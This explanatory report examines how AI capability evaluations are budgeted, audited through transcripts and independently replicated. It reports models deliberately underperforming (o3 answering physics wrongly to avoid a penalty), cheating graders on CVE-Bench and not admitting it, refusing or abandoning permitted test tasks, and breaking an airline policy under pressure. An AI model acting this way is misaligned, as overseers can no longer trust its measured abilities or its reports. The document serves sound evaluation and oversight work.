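| Refusals | How many there were, and whether they counted as failures |
| Staff hours | How long people spent improving prompts, tools and the harness, and what they tried without success |
| Shape of the curve | The score at several budgets, including the cap and half the cap |

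How tokens are counted matters because a harness normally sends much of a run's history back to the model at every step. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of long runs, includes this re-read text in its totals and states that leaving it out would shift a curve sideways without changing its shape. Even so, a budget of 10 million tokens counted one way may be far smaller than 10 million counted another way.

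Telling a model whether its answers are right can exaggerate its ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the score by 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and by 9 points when it did not. Such feedback is realistic in a hacking test, where an attacker can see whether an exploit works, but not in a test of laboratory help, where nobody tells a novice halfway through a procedure that the model's last answer was wrong.

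Refusals need a separate count because an attacker may be able to remove them. According to *Beyond Success Rate*, refusals can largely determine the scores of some recent models on hacking tasks. If a model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, fails in 30 and refuses 40, its score is 30% when refusals count as failures, 50% when the developer leaves them out, and 70% when they count as successes. OpenAI published Astra's biology results with refusals counted as failures and also as successes, which is good practice. AISI's testers learned to look for refusals and faulty tools by reading thousands of test records, as *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes.

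Staff hours are the least familiar request. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and cites research in which it improved models by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The protocol is a checklist for AISI's own researchers. They should:

- set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study
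- keep answers to the test from leaking into the material they use to improve the model
- find and fix gross failures, and make sure that the model uses its tools properly
- try the available prompting techniques until none of them helps any more
- report what did not work as well as what did

A developer could truthfully say that it had followed every item on the checklist, and a reader would still have only process evidence. The checklist becomes useful to outsiders when the developer reports a measured result for each step. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes that includes AISI, asks testers to record what they changed in each round, why, and how the results changed. If three weeks of work raised a model's score from 20% to 35% and the final week added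 nothing, a reader has some reason to think that the testers had elicited most of the model's capability. If the final week added 8 points, they stopped too soon. The guidance largely leaves tests of AI agents to other documents, but says that its practices apply to many of those tests.

### The objection from cost

Testers can't raise budgets forever. AISI found that success on its hacking tasks grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. In its example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5 after that another 100 million.

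The sums are still modest for a large developer. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. At that average, five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600. Independent reviewers with many models and benchmarks to cover have more trouble meeting the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a bill of $46,000 for 242 agent runs, each through a whole benchmark. The most expensive run on the leaderboard it examined cost about 10,000 times as much as the cheapest.

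AISI's later *Optimal stopping* addresses the problem with a program that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. The trials used public benchmarks of fairly short questions, such as MATH and GPQA, so the saving may be different on day-long hacking tasks. The program also requires more data before stopping when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a rare success may be what the testers are looking for.

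So cost is a good reason to test fewer things but test them thoroughly, or to publish a lower bound labeled as such. It doesn't justify a claim that the model lacks the ability. A developer that stopped at 2 million tokens for lack of money can write that the model solved 5% of tasks at that budget and that its score was still rising.

### Budgets that match an attacker

The other half of the objection is that no real attacker has unlimited computing time. This is fair, and it suggests that the budget should depend on which attackers the developer is worried about. The AISI protocol distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. A small budget and ordinary prompts are reasonable for testing what a bored teenager could do with a chatbot, but not for testing what a state or a criminal group could do.

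Even a small criminal budget can pay for far more attempts than testers normally make. Someone with $10,000 could pay for 1,000 attempts at $10 each. If the model succeeds once in 200 attempts on average, and the attacker can see when it has worked, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. A tester who makes five attempts has about a 2.5% chance of seeing a success, and would most likely report none. The attacker's real chance would be lower if the attempts tend to fail for the same reason, or if the target notices the first few hundred.

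Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is tiny, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more money goes into runs that were already hopeless. AISI suggests using the low point to choose a budget.

The budget with the lowest cost per success suits an attacker looking for value, but it can understate what a richer attacker would achieve. In a hypothetical test with 20 attempts at each budget, runs costing $8 each succeed 8 times, or $20 per success, and runs costing $30 each succeed 10 times, or $60 per success. A spy agency would pay for the higher success rate. A developer that uses the budget with the lowest cost per success should therefore also report results at higher budgets.

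Changing prices also make it harder to match a test's token budget to an attacker's. AISI notes that as tokens get cheaper, more people can afford to use abilities that were once too expensive. A company that serves its model over the internet can repeat the test when prices fall. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it after release, so it has to choose a test budget that reflects what attackers could afford years later.

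### The minimum informative budget

AISI is working to define the "minimum informative budget", the smallest budget at which a result reflects the model and not just the cap. It proposes testing whether a model's reach has stopped rising with more compute. McFadyen and colleagues define reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, which excludes lucky single successes.

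A developer using this rule would run the test at, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 million tokens. If reach is 30%, 38%, 41% and 41%, the smallest informative budget for that model and harness is about 20 million. If it is 30%, 38%, 45% and 51%, the developer hasn't found one yet and has only a lower bound.

The rule has a weakness at the bottom of the scale, where dangerous abilities first appear. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who checked only for completions at 5, 10 and 20 million would have found zero each time, which looks like a plateau. Testers can reduce this risk by giving credit for partial progress, as AISI does with the 32 steps. They can also estimate how many tokens a task should need from the time it takes a human, and use that estimate to decide where to start looking for a plateau.

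Testers also have to work out how many tokens are enough again for each new model. Before November 2025, they had some reason to think that a few million were enough for hacking tasks, since most models got no further with more. A developer that kept the same cap after that would have had a consistent series of scores, but each would have understated its model's ability by more than the last.

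## Reading the raw transcripts: what logs showed that scores did not

A large token budget shows little if the model never works on the task. In one set of hacking tests at AISI, a model spent hundreds of steps at a time submitting a refusal as its answer. The harness marked those attempts as failures, just as it would have if the model had tried everything and got stuck, so only the transcripts showed that the model had refused.

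### What a complete transcript contains

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) groups the contents of a transcript into inputs, execution and outputs. The table splits these groups further.

| Part | What it should include | Faults a reader can find there |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Full instructions, available tools, limits on tokens and time | Ambiguous or contradictory instructions, missing tools |
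| Model output | Comments, written reasoning, every tool call | Refusals, giving up, deliberate underperformance |
| Tool replies | Results and error messages | Missing software, broken test environments, leaked answers |
| End of the run | The final answer and why the run stopped | Runs cut off while the model was still making progress |
| Grading | The grader's instructions, the expected answer, the decision | Right answers marked wrong, and wrong ones marked right |
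| Metadata | Model version, settings, token counts, times | The wrong version, or settings that had no effect |

A partial record can mislead a reader. For example, a reader can't tell whether a model broke a rule without seeing its full instructions, which may be split among the benchmark, the harness and the company that runs the model. Even government testers don't always get the full record. AISI lacked full access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it studied their behaviour in 2026.

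Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of transcripts from public benchmarks and compared what they found with reports from AISI, METR and other testers. They then sorted the faults, partly by whether they push a score up or down. Scores come out too high when a model looks up the answers, takes a shortcut that satisfies the grader, or interferes with the grading. They come out too low for several reasons:

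- The harness counts refusals as failures.
- Tools are missing or don't work. In many tests of AI agents, errors in using tools account for half or more of the failed tasks.
- The grading is faulty. A scoring bug in one set of tests led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict marking in another led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.
- The model underperforms on purpose. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a high score would be penalised.

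When a developer claims that a model can't do something, the faults that lower scores matter most, so a reviewer should start with the failed runs. Inflated scores matter when the developer compares a new model with an old one. If shortcuts raised the old model's score, a new model with the same score may be considerably more capable, and the developer could sincerely report that nothing had changed.

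### AISI's 6,390 hacking transcripts

UK AISI examined transcripts of nine models attempting 71 hacking puzzles ten times each. In each puzzle, the model had to find a hidden string of characters called a flag. The models were released between February 2024 and May 2025 by two unnamed developers, A and B. An attempt ended when the model found the flag, filled its context window (the text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens.

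Newer models generally solved more puzzles, and the newest from each developer solved 55% of them at least once in ten attempts.

The testers began by reading failed attempts at ten of the puzzles. They then had a program count the messages, tool calls and tokens in the transcripts, and search for set phrases. Finally, they asked another AI model to read a subset, one message at a time, and mark statements such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". They found these faults, among others:

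- About 30% of the transcripts from model B4 ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's own messages in them were refusals. B4 used the tool for submitting flags 60,000 times in 710 attempts.
- Model B5 refused in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a warning that the request might break the developer's usage policy.
- Models B1, B2 and B3 often gave up. In the unsolved attempts that AISI scanned, 20% to 60% of their messages declared the puzzle impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do.
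- The same three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the harness expected a call every time.
- AISI had set reasoning to "high", but models A3 and A4 hardly used it.

AISI concluded that it couldn't comment on whether B4 could solve puzzles it had not attempted. How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on how they were spread across the puzzles, because a puzzle counted as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. A model with a 20% chance of success on each real attempt has an 89% chance of solving a puzzle in ten attempts, and still has a 79% chance if it refuses three of them. But a model that refuses all ten attempts at a puzzle scores zero on it, even if it might have found the puzzle easy.

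B4 seems closer to the second pattern. The testers sampled attempts at ten puzzles that no model solved. B4 hardly used the command line or Python on seven of them, so its zeros on those seven are almost no evidence that it couldn't solve them. AISI thought B4 might have scored much higher without the refusals, but did not report a rerun to measure the difference.

The study also shows why one method of checking isn't enough. The AI reader marked almost none of B5's messages on the puzzles it covered, while a phrase search across B5's transcripts found the refusals and policy warnings. A summary of a transcript review can also omit the main fault. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a short version for general readers, reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another triggered policy warnings in 30%. In the full study, both figures appear to belong to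 B5, and the short version leaves out B4's refusals.

### What "under-elicited by nearly 50%" means

Kirgis and colleagues tried their approach on τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test. The model under test answers a customer, played by another AI model, and must follow the airline's written policy. The researchers scored each model by the share of tasks on which it succeeded in all five attempts.

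The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every model failed and on which the better models did relatively worse, since this suggested a flaw in the task. Two AI judges then read the full transcripts and decided whether failed runs should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

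The 13 models averaged 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. In their abstract, Kirgis and colleagues write that performance was "under-elicited by nearly 50%", meaning that the original score was 48% below the corrected one (20.8 is 52% of 40.0). A reader could easily take this to mean 50 percentage points, but the score rose by 19.2 percentage points, which is a 92% increase.

"Under-elicited" is an imprecise word for this, because the researchers only removed faulty tasks and did not give the models better prompts, more tools or more tokens. If the remaining half of the tasks average 40.0% and the full set averages 20.8%, the faulty half must have averaged about 1.6%, so the models almost never passed a faulty task five times out of five.

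Removing tasks that everyone fails raises the average whether those tasks are broken or just hard, so whether the correction is valid depends on the reasons for calling each task faulty. Kirgis and colleagues list a reason for every task they removed. Only after finishing did they discover that a group at Amazon had already checked the same benchmark. The two groups agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, but Amazon's group did not flag five of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues removed, so a reader might want to see the score with those five put back.

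The transcripts also showed differences between models with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break the airline's policy when a customer persisted.

### Cheating in the US government's own tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tests AI models. In a 2025 piece for CAISI, Hamin and Edelman describe how it searched its old transcripts for cheating. They count a model as cheating when it solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid.

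*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the automated reader that CAISI built because it couldn't read every transcript by hand. Three AI models read each transcript along with a list of known kinds of cheating, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases that averaged 5 or more.

On two public benchmarks, one of hacking puzzles and one of software repairs, models succeeded by cheating in about 0.3% of transcripts. They did so in 4.8% of transcripts on a private version of CVE-Bench, where models must exploit a known software flaw, mostly by producing the required effect on the target without using the flaw. CAISI had people check every successful cheat it reported, so few should be false alarms, but the automated reader may have missed others, so the percentages are lower bounds. Models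 attempted to cheat much more often than they succeeded.

The 4.8% is a share of all transcripts, including failures, so cheating accounts for a larger share of the successes. If models had succeeded in 24% of runs (an invented figure), one success in five would have been false. The test was supposed to measure the ability to exploit a particular kind of flaw, so a reviewer needs to know whether the score reflects that ability or the ability to bring a server down through any weakness. Some people would still count the false successes, and they have a fair point about danger, since a real attacker doesn't care which weakness works.

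According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI also learned from transcripts posted by other testers that they ran the software benchmark offline, while it had been running the benchmark with internet access. The scores therefore weren't strictly comparable. CAISI found this in the transcripts because the benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting.

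UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it some of the time, and that cheating seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers can't rely on asking the models, which did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Often the models had not mentioned the cheating in their written reasoning either, so a reader has to check the actions recorded in the transcript.

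AISI says it reads transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in them. Until AISI also says how many transcripts its staff read and how they chose them, this is a description of procedure rather than a measurement.

### Reviewing a set of transcripts

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), sets out a procedure for testers analysing their own logs. The group includes staff of AISI, CAISI and METR. An outside reviewer can follow most of the procedure, but should choose the sample rather than leave that to the testers.

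The reviewer begins with a question that can be answered with a number, such as in what share of the failed runs the model refused or lacked a working tool. "Why did the model fail?" is too vague. The question also determines how much evidence the reviewer needs. One confirmed case is enough to show that a model sometimes deletes a database, but correcting a score requires a reliable rate.

Next, the developer gives the reviewer a numbered list of every run, including any that it stopped early or left out of the results. The total should equal the number of tasks times the attempts per task, which in AISI's study was 710 for each model. The reviewer picks run numbers at random, and the developer hands over those transcripts. If the developer picks them, it may choose clean ones without meaning to.

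Dubois and colleagues advise reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, so that the reviewer can cover more of them. They also suggest seeking out runs that hit a token limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. These hand-picked transcripts help the reviewer find faults but can't be used to estimate how common they are, so the reviewer needs the random sample as well.

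Reading transcripts by hand soon becomes impractical, so the reviewer can build a scanner, a program or AI model that looks for one specific thing in every transcript. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduces a free tool for running scanners over thousands of transcripts. In the paper's example, models had done unexpectedly badly at hacking puzzles, and Dubois and colleagues found refusals when they read transcripts by hand. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others phrased differently. The researchers therefore defined four levels of refusal, from none to persistent, and had an AI model classify whole transcripts.

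The researchers checked the scanner against 400 transcripts that one of them had labelled by hand. It had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether the model refused. F1 combines precision (the share of the scanner's flags that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that it finds), and 1 is perfect. The score is impressive, but refusals are among the easiest things to recognise. The researchers also rewrote one definition after looking at the validation results, so they would need new transcripts to test the final version fairly. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner but attributes the score to Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced it.

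AI judges do worse on harder questions. In the airline study, the researchers considered 25 of the 50 tasks faulty and the rest sound. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the faulty tasks and 12 of the sound ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 and 9. These results may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the researchers made their own decisions after seeing an automated list.

A scanner's error rates matter most when the fault is rare. Suppose that 1% of AISI's 6,390 transcripts, or 64, contain some fault. A scanner that catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of clean transcripts would flag 61 real cases and 127 false ones. Two-thirds of its flags would be wrong, and a developer that reported the raw count would put the fault at 2.9% instead of 1%. A reviewer who knows both error rates can work back to the true figure:

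true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The estimated true fault rate here is (2.9% − 2%) ÷ (95% − 2%), or about 1%. Without the monitor's error rates, "our automated monitor flagged 2.9% of runs" is consistent with almost any fault rate from zero to rather more than 2.9%.

### How many transcripts are enough

Suppose that a reviewer reads n randomly chosen transcripts and finds no fault. The fault could still exist, but it can't be very common. The 95% upper bound on its rate is the rate at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

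upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 transcripts this gives 4.9%, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in a share p of runs, the reviewer needs:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

A fault in 1% of runs takes 299 transcripts. The table applies the formula to some of the rates that AISI and CAISI found.

| Rate of the fault | Example | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 60 |
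|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | B4's refusals | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | B5's refusals | 29 | 99.8% |
| 4.8% | Cheating on CVE-Bench | 61 | 95% |
| 1% | None | 299 | 45% |
| 0.3% | Cheating on the hacking puzzles | 998 | 16% |

An afternoon spent reading the transcripts would have exposed the most important fault in AISI's study, but a person reading by hand will almost always miss rare cheating. CAISI also warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour.

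These numbers hold only if the reader notices every fault and the runs are independent. A reader who notices 80% of faults needs 373 transcripts for the 1% fault, instead of 299. A broken task will usually spoil every attempt at it, so 60 transcripts from six tasks provide much less information about the whole test than one transcript from each of 60 tasks.

The reviewer should also draw a separate sample for each model. B4's refusals made up only about 3% of the 6,390 transcripts. Someone who read 60 transcripts drawn from the whole collection would expect to find two refusals and might dismiss them as a nuisance, even though refusals affected nearly a third of B4's attempts.

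Reviewers can also use sampling to check for cases a scanner missed. In the invented example, the scanner left about 6,200 transcripts unflagged. If a reviewer reads 299 of these and finds no missed cases, there could still be up to about 62 among the 6,200, roughly as many as the scanner caught.

### What happened when journals asked for raw data

Nobody has measured how often access to transcripts changes a verdict on an AI model. Biomedical journal editors have some evidence on the equivalent question of whether seeing the raw data changes their judgement of a study.

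In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021), John Carlisle, an editor of the journal, assessed 526 randomised trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. He had a spreadsheet of each patient's data for 153 trials, and only the manuscript with its summary figures for the other 373. He concluded that 67 of the 153 (44%) contained false data, such as duplicated rows, compared with 6 of the 373 (2%). He judged 40 of the 153 (26%) so badly affected that the trial was worthless, compared with 3 of the 373 (1%).

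The gap is partly due to selection, because editors' suspicions influenced which authors had to send their data. Carlisle also judged the trials himself, knowing which ones came with spreadsheets. So the 44% isn't an estimate for trials in general. But selection is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference, and duplicated rows are hard to detect in a table of averages.

*No raw data, no science* (2020) covers 180 manuscripts that Tsuyoshi Miyakawa had handled since early 2017 as editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain*. He sent 41 back before review with a request for raw data. Authors withdrew 21 of these without sending any, and he rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data they sent were insufficient.

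Miyakawa chose which authors to ask and had no comparison group. Some of those who withdrew may have found it easier to try another journal. His figures are better evidence that many authors couldn't or wouldn't support their results when asked than that the results were wrong.

Both editors were concerned about fabrication, while the faults in AI transcripts are mostly honest mistakes by testers or odd behaviour by models. In both cases, a reader with only the summary has little chance of finding the problem. Miyakawa's experience also suggests that refusing to supply the record is some evidence of a problem, though the evidence is weaker for an AI developer, which may have better reasons to refuse.

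### Objections to handing over transcripts

A transcript from a biology test may contain instructions that nobody should publish, but a reviewer with clearance should still be able to read it. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. In its own study, AISI disclosed only part of the material. It kept its instructions to the models private but described them, invented sample tasks in the style of the real ones, and blacked out names in the passages it quoted.

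Much of the useful information in transcripts isn't hazardous. AISI traced B4's refusals from the number of messages in each transcript, before any scanner had run. A developer could publish the length of every run, the reason it stopped, and the number of tool errors and refusals, without publishing anything the model wrote about pathogens.

Trade secrets are harder to handle, since a model's written reasoning may help competitors copy the model. A confidentiality agreement can cover this, as one did when METR read transcripts for the gpt-oss review, but the reviewer must then be free to publish counts of faults. CAISI suggests that testers who can't share transcripts at all should describe their settings and how they looked for cheating. That would help, but it is process evidence, and readers would still need to know how many faults the search found.

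A developer might also share only transcripts that make its tests look good. The reviewer can prevent this by choosing transcripts at random, provided the list of runs is complete. The developer can publish a hash of the list before the reviewer chooses, so that nobody can remove a run unnoticed afterwards.

The last objection is that AI readers of transcripts are themselves unreliable, so every check needs another check. Kirgis and colleagues answer that recognising a behaviour in a text is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps, so a model that is a poor agent can still be a decent reader. The airline results only partly support this, because the AI judges missed very little but raised many false alarms. They are therefore suited to selecting transcripts for a person to read, but not to giving the final verdict. AISI likewise still combines its monitor with manual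 review. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes one of its newer tools, Transect, which helps testers check their interpretation of a run against the transcript.

At this scale, cost is a weak reason not to check every transcript. AISI paid about £30 to have an AI model check 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement, or about 33 pence each. At that price, running the same check on all 6,390 transcripts would have cost about £2,100, and probably less because successful runs are shorter.

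### Five samples for the European Commission

Developers of the most advanced models who sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to send the Commission's AI Office a model report containing "at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation". The samples can be single answers or whole runs by an agent. Developers must also include any runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can later request a sufficiently large number of further random samples.

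The code is optional, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could not begin enforcing the Act's rules on these models until 2 August 2026. The full model report goes to the AI Office, not the public, so journalists and outside researchers won't see the samples unless the developer publishes them.

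Five samples are enough to show what kind of task a test contains, which none of the three 2025 model reports did for biology, but they are far too few to find most faults. If five transcripts are clean, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs with a fault is still 45%, and a sample of five would miss a fault as common as B4's refusals about one time in six. The provision for further samples is therefore more valuable, because the AI Office could use it to request 60 runs from the test that a developer's claim depends on and choose which ones.

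## Repeating the measurement independently: three disputed scores

The transcripts a developer hands over come from its own runs, with questions, settings and a model version it chose. Reviewers who read them can find refusals and broken tools, but they can't tell what score another tester would have got. That requires independent replication, a new run of the measurement by people the original tester does not control.

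In three cases, published scores for OpenAI's models seemed to conflict. Both sets of numbers may well have been correct in each case. They differed because the tests were not quite the same. A reviewer has to know what changed between the tests before deciding what a new score refutes.

### What a second run can refute

| Type of replication | What the second tester does | What a different result can refute | What it can miss |
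|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | Runs the same model version on the same questions, with the same harness and settings | The reported number | A poor choice of questions or settings, which the rerun copies |
| Rerun under the test-maker's rules | Uses the format and settings that the test's authors recommend | A comparison with experts or other models that relied on different rules | Leaked answers and errors in the answer key |
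| Fresh test | Writes or finds new questions on the same ability | The claim that the score reflects a general ability | A misreported original score |

A lower score on a new test is hard to interpret, because its questions may be more difficult. Testers can check this by giving both tests to the same group of experts. If the experts do equally well on both and the model drops from 80% to 50%, the original score probably depended on something specific to the old questions, such as answers in the training data.

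A score can move from above the human baseline to below it even when a developer reruns its own test. In its o3 report, OpenAI gave a version of the model with web access and no refusals 43% on ProtocolQA, just above the median scientist's 42%, a difference of about one question out of 108. In a later report, on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave the same version a score below the scientists' median and explained that it had done more to remove contamination (answers the model could look up).

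### When two scores really disagree

Suppose that a developer reports that its model answered 59 of 100 questions correctly. An outside tester gives the model 100 different questions of the same kind, and it answers 50. The standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce, is:

√(0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 100) = 0.070, or 7.0 points

The gap of 9 points is therefore about 1.3 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both sets, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −5 to 23 points, so the second score neither confirms nor contradicts the first. Each set would need about 240 questions for a 9-point gap to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for treating a difference as real.

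A reviewer can detect smaller differences between the two runs if both use the same 100 questions. With separate sets, one tester may happen to get more of the hard questions. Sharing the questions removes this source of error, and the reviewer can then compare the runs using only the questions on which they differ.

Say that the model gets 48 questions right in both runs and 39 wrong in both. It gets 11 right only in the developer's run and 2 right only in the outsider's. The scores are still 59% and 50%, but the standard error is now:

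√(11 + 2 − (11 − 2)² ÷ 100) ÷ 100 = 0.035, or 3.5 points

The same gap is now about 2.6 standard errors. If the two runs were equally good, each of the 13 disputed questions would have an even chance of favoring either run, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would happen about 2% of the time. Using the same questions in both runs helps more when the runs agree more often. Had they differed on 49 questions, split 29 to 20, the standard error would be 6.9 points, barely lower than with different questions.

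This calculation requires more than the two totals. A reviewer should ask each tester for a list of question numbers marked right or wrong, which the tester can share without revealing what the questions contain.

Published margins of error often cover only part of the uncertainty. In April 2026, SecureBio gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 its 322-question virology test at least ten times and reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3%. A margin that narrow can only describe how much the score varies between runs on the same questions. Treating the 322 questions as a sample of all such problems could add a standard error of up to 2.8 points. OpenAI's o3 report similarly states that its confidence intervals mainly reflect variation between attempts at the same problem. So 0.3 points may be a reasonable margin for rerunning the same test, but it is far too small for comparing the score with one from a test with new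 questions.

### Two models with the same virology score

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. For its o3 report, OpenAI used an early set of 350 questions and had the models choose a single answer to each. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the new model was no better at this kind of work.

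SecureBio recommends the harder format that its human experts faced, which requires every correct answer. Reed and colleagues point out that o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% when SecureBio ran them in that format.

If a question has three correct answers, a model that recognises only one of them gets the same mark in OpenAI's format as a model that recognises all three. SecureBio's format distinguishes between the two models. Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may have been close to the most that models could score on the easier version. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT agent, a newer system, did no better than earlier models on the company's 350 questions, which fits this suggestion. Chance may also have contributed, because two scores of 59% on separate sets of 350 questions would be compatible with a true difference of up to about 7 points.

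The 9-point gap in SecureBio's results is harder to attribute to chance. With 322 questions, the gap would be about 2.3 standard errors even if the models had answered separate sets. SecureBio had also changed the question set slightly since OpenAI's test, so the format wasn't the only difference between the two tests. But a slight change is unlikely to create a gap between two models that both answered the new version.

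SecureBio's rerun showed that o3 was better than o1 at troubleshooting virology. OpenAI's 59% was still a correct score, but for a different version of the test. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report came out. The new scores were lower but more worrying, because they showed that models were still improving at a skill where progress had seemed to stop.

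OpenAI has since started using the harder format. Its report on a later model, GPT-Rosalind 5.5, lists a virology test in which more than one answer may be correct. SecureBio has also continued to test OpenAI's models, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model a score of about 54%. Readers can therefore follow SecureBio's series of scores, 35%, 44%, 52% and 54%, without adjusting for a change of format.

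### What happened to o3's 25%

FrontierMath is a collection of hundreds of original mathematics problems. A typical problem would take a specialist several hours. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI unveiled o3 and announced that it had solved just over 25% of the problems. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April. Two days later Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, published its own score of around 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The gap between this and OpenAI's score is about four standard errors, too large for chance to explain.

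BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch's possible explanations for the difference between its score and OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing time. It also probably used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a newer set of 290.

The change of problems can't fully explain the drop to 10% if the newer set included all the old problems. A quarter of the old 180 is 45, so even if o3 had failed all 110 new problems, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16%.

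The model itself had changed too. The clearest evidence comes from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that writes reasoning tests for AI and tested both versions on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. According to its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the December version scored 76%, and 88% with more computing time. The public version scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, with less computing time available. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general.

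The puzzle scores probably exaggerate how much general ability the public model had lost. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the December version's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the public version had no direct training on it.

Epoch's run showed that the model customers received could not solve a quarter of FrontierMath. It doesn't show that OpenAI misreported its December result, since the results OpenAI published then included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Because OpenAI never released the December model, no outsider can repeat the test exactly or work out how much each explanation contributed to the gap between the scores.

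Another reason to want an independent check was that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. This became public only on the day OpenAI announced its record score, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports. Epoch's lead mathematician would not vouch for the 25% score before Epoch had run its own test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see nearly all the solutions. Epoch was preparing 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive only the questions.

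OpenAI had access to the solutions, but that is not evidence that it trained o3 on them. An exact rerun on the same problems would have given the same high score whether or not it had. Only a test on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen could distinguish the two cases.

The 25% score no longer indicates what AI can do in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). That corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private, so the tier is saturated.

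### Astra's 62.7% and 99.9%

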